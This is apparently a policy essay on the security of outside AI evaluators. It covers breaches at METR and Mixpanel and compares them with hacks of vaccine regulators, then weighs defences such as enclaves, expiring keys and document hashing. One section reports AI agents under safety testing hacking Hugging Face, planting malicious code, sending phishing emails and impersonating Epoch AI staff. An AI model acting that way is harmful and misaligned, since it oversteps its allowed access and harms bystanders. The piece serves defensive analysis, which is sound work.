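OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to measure activity on the website for its API, the service that gives businesses and programmers access to its models. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel discovered that an intruder had entered part of its systems and copied some customer data. OpenAI told its users that the data included limited information about some API customers. The intruder did not get any conversations, passwords, API keys or payment details, and did not enter OpenAI's own systems.

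Apostol writes in *Mixpanel Breach Exposes Limited OpenAI API User Analytics Data* that the attack began with phishing by text message and that the breach did not affect ChatGPT users. But OpenAI's notice lists among those affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, who had sent requests to its help centre or logged in to the API website.

No public evidence connects the theft to a state. The stolen data would have been of little use to someone who wanted a model or a test result, but information that identifies a company's customers is useful for phishing. A fake OpenAI email is more convincing if the sender knows the recipient has an account. Some evaluators are also API customers, but it is unknown whether the stolen data included any of them.

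Mixpanel held far less sensitive information than ICON or Signant Health did in the vaccine trials.

### When the test itself causes the harm

In 2026, AI models attacked several organisations while being tested. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that in July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing and without human direction. According to The Record, AISI disclosed in August that an agent built by Anthropic had invented online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to the project's developers during one of the institute's security tests.

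In October, AI agents targeted Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed its site and impersonated staff during an alignment evaluation involving another organisation, Trajectory Labs. The agents did not reach any private data.

These accidents show that testing can harm a partner or a bystander. No state caused them, so they are not evidence that foreign governments target evaluators. However, they could make a real attack harder to recognise, because an evaluator that finds strange login attempts in its records now has to ask whether they came from a spy, a criminal or a colleague's experiment.

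### How much does the lack of a public case prove?

Finding no public case of an attack on an AI evaluator would prove little. In November 2020, someone looking for a public case of a state hacking a European medicines regulator would probably not have found one. But if de Volkskrant's sources were right, Chinese spies had hacked the European Medicines Agency earlier that year, and Russian spies were in its systems that November.

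The first difficulty is that attacks are hard to detect. METR took three weeks to notice a thief who used $600,000 of model time, and a spy who only read email would leave far fewer traces. OpenAI in 2024 and METR in 2026 both learned from outsiders that hackers were targeting them. A smaller evaluator without such contacts might never find out that it was a target.

Attacks also take time to become public. TA419 had been active since at least April 2025, but the first public report on it came about a year and a half later. METR waited more than five months to disclose the theft of its key and almost four to disclose the May attack. With similar delays, a state operation against an evaluator that began in the summer of 2026 could easily still be secret.

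Many victims don't disclose attacks. A private evaluator might lose work if it admitted a breach, so METR's detailed account is unusual. AISI is part of a British government department, which might also prefer to keep an intrusion secret. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, which would have to tell Congress about a major breach, but Congress might not tell the public.

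Chinese hackers read the Commerce Secretary's email in 2023, before the department had a body that tested AI models. But Proofpoint finds that Chinese groups consistently target governments, so someone working for a state has probably sent a phishing email to AISI or CAISI.

How far the absence of a public case should lower our estimate that an attack has happened depends on how likely an attack is to be disclosed. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has broken into at least one evaluator or testing body. If a break-in had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public by now, the absence of a public case lowers that estimate to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5), or about 44 per cent. If the chance of disclosure was 80 per cent, the estimate falls to about 17 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the delays at METR and in the TA419 case suggest that,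 for recent attacks at least, the true chance of disclosure is closer to 20 per cent than to 80.

The same reasoning doesn't justify starting with a high estimate. Evaluators are a small, young group, and a state that wants to know about a model can also attack its developer, as somebody tried to do in 2024. Hurel and colleagues describe the security risks of outside access, including exploitation by states, as "poorly mapped", which is a fair description of the evidence for both high and low estimates.

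### How close are these cases to the vaccine attacks?

The vaccine attacks varied, so the table compares each AI case with one of them, the EMA breach. In that breach, the victim officially evaluated the product, the attacker was reportedly a state, and someone used the stolen files to discredit the victim.

| AI case | Victim | Attacker | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, May 2026 | Close: holds several developers' secrets and publishes judgements | Different: apparently criminals | Different: money, perhaps through access to models |
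| METR, March 2026 | Close, but perhaps hit by chance | Unknown, probably a criminal | Different: free use of public models |
| AI policy experts, 2026 | Partly similar: they influence policy but do not test models | Close: a suspected state group | Partly similar: information about policy |
| Chip companies and analysts, 2025 | Partly similar: suppliers, and outsiders who follow many companies | Close: suspected state groups | Partly similar: spying on an industry |
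| OpenAI employees, 2024 | Different: the developer itself | Fairly close, on weaker evidence | Partly similar: probably technical information |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Partly similar: a supplier, but with little sensitive data | Unknown | Unknown |
| Testing accidents, 2026 | Mixed: a host of models, software developers and a research group | Different: AI agents under test | None comparable |

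The May attack on METR has the victim most similar to those in the vaccine attacks, and the 2026 phishing of policy experts has the most similar attacker and purpose. Nothing suggests that the two groups of hackers were connected. Neither a state's interest in AI policy nor a criminal's interest in METR shows that a state wants an evaluator's test results.

Several of the AI cases look more like the lesser-known vaccine attacks than like the attack on EMA. The hackers who targeted METR in May seem to have wanted something they could turn into money, like the ransomware gangs that hit trial contractors and factories. The false invitations from Parker, like the Haier emails, used a trusted name to collect passwords, though the evidence that a state was involved is stronger in the AI case.

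The publication of the stolen files is the feature of the EMA breach that has no counterpart so far. If anyone had published an evaluator's stolen email, altered or not, journalists and the evaluator would probably have noticed. The public record is therefore better evidence against a prominent leak of this kind than against a break-in.

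## How can outside testers be protected without weakening their scrutiny?

After the two attacks of 2026, METR shortened the life of its credentials, moved its public websites onto separate infrastructure and hired a security lead. Such measures cost an evaluator money and make its work somewhat less convenient. Other measures, such as working only on the developer's computers, also limit what the evaluator can find out and publish.

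### Which access creates which risk

The RUSI paper's risk ratings come from a table called the Access–Risk Matrix. Hurel and colleagues use "high" for access that is a main way of carrying out an attack, "medium" for access that clearly helps, and "low" for access that contributes only indirectly. The paper's summary mentions six kinds of access, but the matrix has eight rows.

| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Access that outlasts the test |
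|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing its internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
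| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues give questioning a medium rating for model theft. That seems low for distillation, which means training an imitation on a model's answers and is impossible without them. They may have been thinking of the other form of theft, copying the weights, for which questioning is of little use.

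Permission to change a model gets a high rating for access that outlasts the test because, if the developer forgets to close an evaluator's account, an intruder who finds it can alter the model after the test ends, perhaps by planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour). The bug on METR's website supports the high rating of evaluation results for accidental exposure.

A dash in the table means "not applicable", but it doesn't guarantee safety. Hurel and colleagues write that stolen logins and lingering access increase the danger of every kind of access, yet they put dashes in four of the sixteen cells in those two columns. One of the four is in the stolen logins column, in the row for tools and environment, which covers the API credentials testers use. METR lost such a credential in March 2026.

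Hurel and colleagues also propose technical, procedural and contractual measures. They assign all the technical ones, including two-step verification and hardware keys, to the developer. Nearly all the rest, such as security training and breach notification, are joint duties. They assign none to the evaluator alone, so nobody in particular is responsible for the evaluator's mailboxes, where an attacker would look for material like EMA's emails. They list no measures against model manipulation, though letting evaluators retrain a model only in an isolated environment, which they propose against safety bypass, would help.

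### On the developer's premises

Tlaie and Farrell argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) that testing on the developer's premises is the safest arrangement because the developer keeps full control over the weights and training data. They thought mandatory inspections were unrealistic at the time, since governments might fear espionage by foreign inspectors, and recommended voluntary visits in the meantime. Such visits now take place. METR's team has worked at Anthropic since October 2026, while OpenAI's arrangements with its four assessors are still pilots. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that evaluators inside a company can have deeper access under stronger security controls.

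The terms that Transluce published for its six weeks at OpenAI show what a tester may have to give up. OpenAI approves the visiting staff, supplies their computers and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can use some of its own tools and keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research has argued that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, so this restriction could keep the most important findings from the public. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

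A developer could also record every question a tester types on its computers, and later train a model to pass the same test.

Evaluators have tried to make up for these limits by describing them. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research obtained the right to publicly explain the limits of its own OpenAI pilot. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report, METR tries to mark each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence. Readers can then judge how far to trust those conclusions, though they still can't check them.

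Critics doubt that this is enough. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of partners but finds the access narrower than Sam Altman had promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions.

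### Remote accounts that expire

In remote testing, the older and more common arrangement, the evaluator logs in to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each tester needs, and a record of who opened what.

These are simple precautions, but many attacks are simple too. Tlaie and Farrell rank threats to remote testing by the resources an attacker needs, from level 1 (hobbyists) to level 5 (the best-funded state operations). A key that someone accidentally posts in public is a level 1 threat, and phishing for a tester's login is level 2.

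A tester whose account expires too early can't rerun a test. The evaluator in the invented leak needed a second test to correct its figure of 12 runs in 40. If its access had ended before then, it would have had only the wrong result. Charnock and colleagues add that other researchers need lasting access to the same version of a model to replicate a finding.

Developers can avoid much of this drawback by issuing logins that expire quickly but renew automatically until the test ends. A key might last one day and renew every morning for two months. The thief who used METR's key consumed nearly $29,000 of model time a day on average. A key that expired daily might have reduced the loss to about that amount, but only if the thief could not get the next key. METR found that the thief had also set up lasting access to the researcher's rented computer, where a new key would probably have appeared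 the next morning.

### Computing that hides each side's secrets

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that hides a program and its data even from whoever runs the machine. In an evaluation, the developer would send encrypted weights and the tester would send encrypted questions. The hardware would give both sides signed proof of which program was running, and if the proof was correct, they would release their keys to the enclave. The program would then decrypt the material, run the test and send out only the agreed results. The tester would not get the weights, and the developer would not see the questions.

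In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought enclaves were the most promising way to keep such data private, but they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Another method, homomorphic encryption, does calculations on data without decrypting it. They considered it far from ready for modern language models.

The technology was not yet routine in early 2026. Charnock and colleagues wrote that such privacy tools probably had to become more efficient and less burdensome before evaluators could rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, needed all parties to be online at once. They also wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried full white-box access on closed models, the kind of access that enclaves would do most to make safe.

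Even a fast enclave would restrict the tester. The two sides have to agree on the program in advance, and a tester who receives only a score may miss a strange answer that would have suggested a better question. Tlaie and Farrell also warn that the most capable attackers might learn secrets from a computer's timing or power consumption.

### Smaller and separate records

An evaluator can also hold less information and limit who can see each part of it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers who are evaluating an unreleased model can generate or read its answers. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They also make a restricted copy of their code for each evaluation. The policy also covers small slips, such as calendar entries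 that appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. These rules were already in use in February 2026.

Separation works only if people store data in the right place, which did not happen with METR's exposed transcripts. It also weakens the research, because colleagues who can't see the data can't find mistakes in it and may not notice that two developers' models fail in the same way.

### Would these measures have stopped the EMA intruders?

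The EMA intruders reportedly used an intercepted token to register their own device. METR's login rules would have made that harder. METR accepts only logins under FIDO2, the standard behind passkeys, which depend on a secret key stored on a device. It also restricts most services to devices it has approved in advance, so an intruder with a valid code but an unknown device would fail that check.

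FIDO2 does not secure delivery, because a new employee still has to register the first key. If the organisation emails a registration link, an attacker who can read the email can use the link before the employee does. Handing over a hardware key in person is safer. For staff at home during the pandemic, EMA could have sent the key by courier and given the activation code by phone.

An alert about a new device might have helped, depending on who received it. METR's system sends requests to confirm new logins. At EMA, such a request might have gone to a mailbox the intruders were reading, and a new user would have expected to see a new device. Security staff could have phoned the employee instead. But if the intruders worked through an employee's home computer, as the German journalists reported, EMA's system might have recognised the device and raised no alert.

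Storing each company's files separately could have limited the theft. It would have done less to limit the leak, because some of the most damaging documents were the agency's own emails. A rule to delete old mail would not have removed those emails, because they were only days or weeks old when the intruders lost access.

Good rules also do not protect systems they do not cover, such as the personally rented computer that exposed METR's key. METR has since tightened its policy on keeping credentials and data on equipment it does not own, and now reviews researchers' public applications for security.

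### Preparing for a doctored leak

The measures Hurel and colleagues propose could make a theft less likely, but none helps an evaluator prove that a leaker has altered a document. To be able to prove that, an evaluator has to prepare before the theft.

An evaluator can start by signing its final reports digitally. But a leaker is more likely to publish emails and drafts, and the evaluator can keep hashes of those. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different code. Every night, the evaluator could list the hashes of all its new documents and publish a single hash of the list, which reveals nothing about the documents' contents. After a leak, it could produce an original and prove that the document existed on the date it claims. Tlaie and Farrell suggest similar tamper-evident records for test results.

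Hashes cannot show which words someone changed and, like email signatures, they do not work on screenshots. Publishing them also makes it harder for an evaluator to deny an embarrassing email that is real.

The evaluator still needs the original transcript to show what a forger added, but security rules can prevent it from keeping one. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require the destruction of data to protect against model theft. The developer could keep a copy, but if the leak is used to accuse the evaluator of covering up for that developer, few sceptics would trust that copy. An encrypted copy held by an independent archive would be more convincing, although it would also give thieves another target.

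Codenames also make false claims about stolen emails harder to refute. Someone who steals emails about "playful-panda" may not know which model they concern, but can publish them and claim they are about any developer's model. To disprove this, the evaluator would have to say which model it had tested, or at least name one it had not. METR warns its staff against both, because even ruling out a model helps others work out which one was tested.

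An evaluator could choose in advance an outside body to compare suspect documents with the originals, as Citizen Lab did for David Satter. The developer could agree in the contract to let this body see the originals and state publicly what has changed. The OpenAI Foundation's committee could do part of this for Transluce, since it will have the complete report. But the committee belongs to the organisation behind the developer, and it may not have Transluce's emails.

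An evaluator's first public statement after a leak should contain only what it has already checked, so that it does not have to revise the statement as EMA and WADA did. It could say that someone has published 14 of its emails, and that it has compared three with the originals but not yet checked the other eleven. It could add that two of the three are complete, and that the third lacks a reply, sent two days later, which corrected the figure of 12 runs in 40. The evaluator would need the developer's permission to mention the figures, and should get it before a leak, when there is time to negotiate.

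### Is security a good reason to limit access?

Developers fear theft and tampering, and the attacks on METR show that hackers do target evaluators. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that limited access makes the tests unreliable. Testers who can only question a model see a tiny share of its possible behaviors, so they may miss a dangerous ability or a backdoor. They may also raise false alarms if they have no time to repeat a test.

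Suppose a model behaves dangerously in response to one prompt in a million, and a tester tries 100,000 random prompts a week. The chance of seeing the behaviour is 1 − 0.999999<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 10 per cent, after one week, and about 33 per cent after four. Four weeks of random prompts would therefore probably miss it, although real testers choose their prompts more cleverly. A tester who could also examine the model's internals might find signs of the behaviour without triggering it.

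Charnock and colleagues explain that under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4. The code is vaguer about access. It calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, without specifying what any of these involves. A developer and an evaluator can therefore disagree about what access is appropriate while both claiming to follow the code.

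Limited access also makes evaluators dependent on developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, with level 1 being the best of current practice. At level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

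Brundage and colleagues answer the security argument by noting that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their networks. The procedures are comparable, but stolen financial records lose value as they age, and a thief could use some models, unlike those records, to carry out a cyberattack. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the problem well and whose employers would benefit from more auditing.

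The sharpest disagreement over security is about fine-tuning, in which a tester trains a model further on chosen data to see what it can be made to do. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in their middle level of access. They say developers can clearly provide this level and that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model the most dangerous kind of access. The two groups may be describing different situations. Charnock and colleagues assume that the developer has safeguards, such as an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers. A tester who retrains a separate copy on those servers does not affect the model that everyone else uses.

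An evaluator can test a developer's security argument by asking for the same information under stricter conditions. After the attacks on METR, a developer has good reason not to send training details to an evaluator's office. But if it also refuses to show them to approved visitors on its own computers, the fear of a break-in at the evaluator no longer explains the refusal. The developer might still worry about what visitors remember, but contracts and waiting periods before they join a rival can reduce that risk. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

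### Security standards and who pays

When the RUSI paper appeared, there was no shared international standard for evaluators' access to frontier models. Hurel and colleagues call for a joint security standard and a compulsory check of each evaluator's defences before access is granted. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard already sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document how Transluce worked at OpenAI. One requirement is that evaluators have enough technical access to carry out the test. This protects the quality of the evaluation but not the evaluator's network.

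Evaluators can also use general security standards. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certificate, and already had it when the thief took the key. Type I means that an auditor has examined the design of an organization's controls at one point in time. The stricter Type II also tests whether the controls work over a longer period.

Developers pay some of the costs of testing. OpenAI will cover computing, devices and workspace for Transluce, which accepts no fee. Under the EU code, developers of models with systemic risks should give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Free access does not cover the cost of an evaluator's own security. METR has a new security lead and is adding a full-time security engineer, and a much smaller group would need similar expertise. Strict security requirements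 could therefore leave testing to a few large organisations, each holding more developers' secrets for attackers to steal.

If developers also paid for evaluators' security, evaluators would depend on them even more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they call for urgent work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

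Donations are one alternative. Brundage's institute, AVERI, which promotes such audits, has raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Some of the money came from employees of leading AI companies. They gave as individuals, but their donations are still not entirely separate from the industry.
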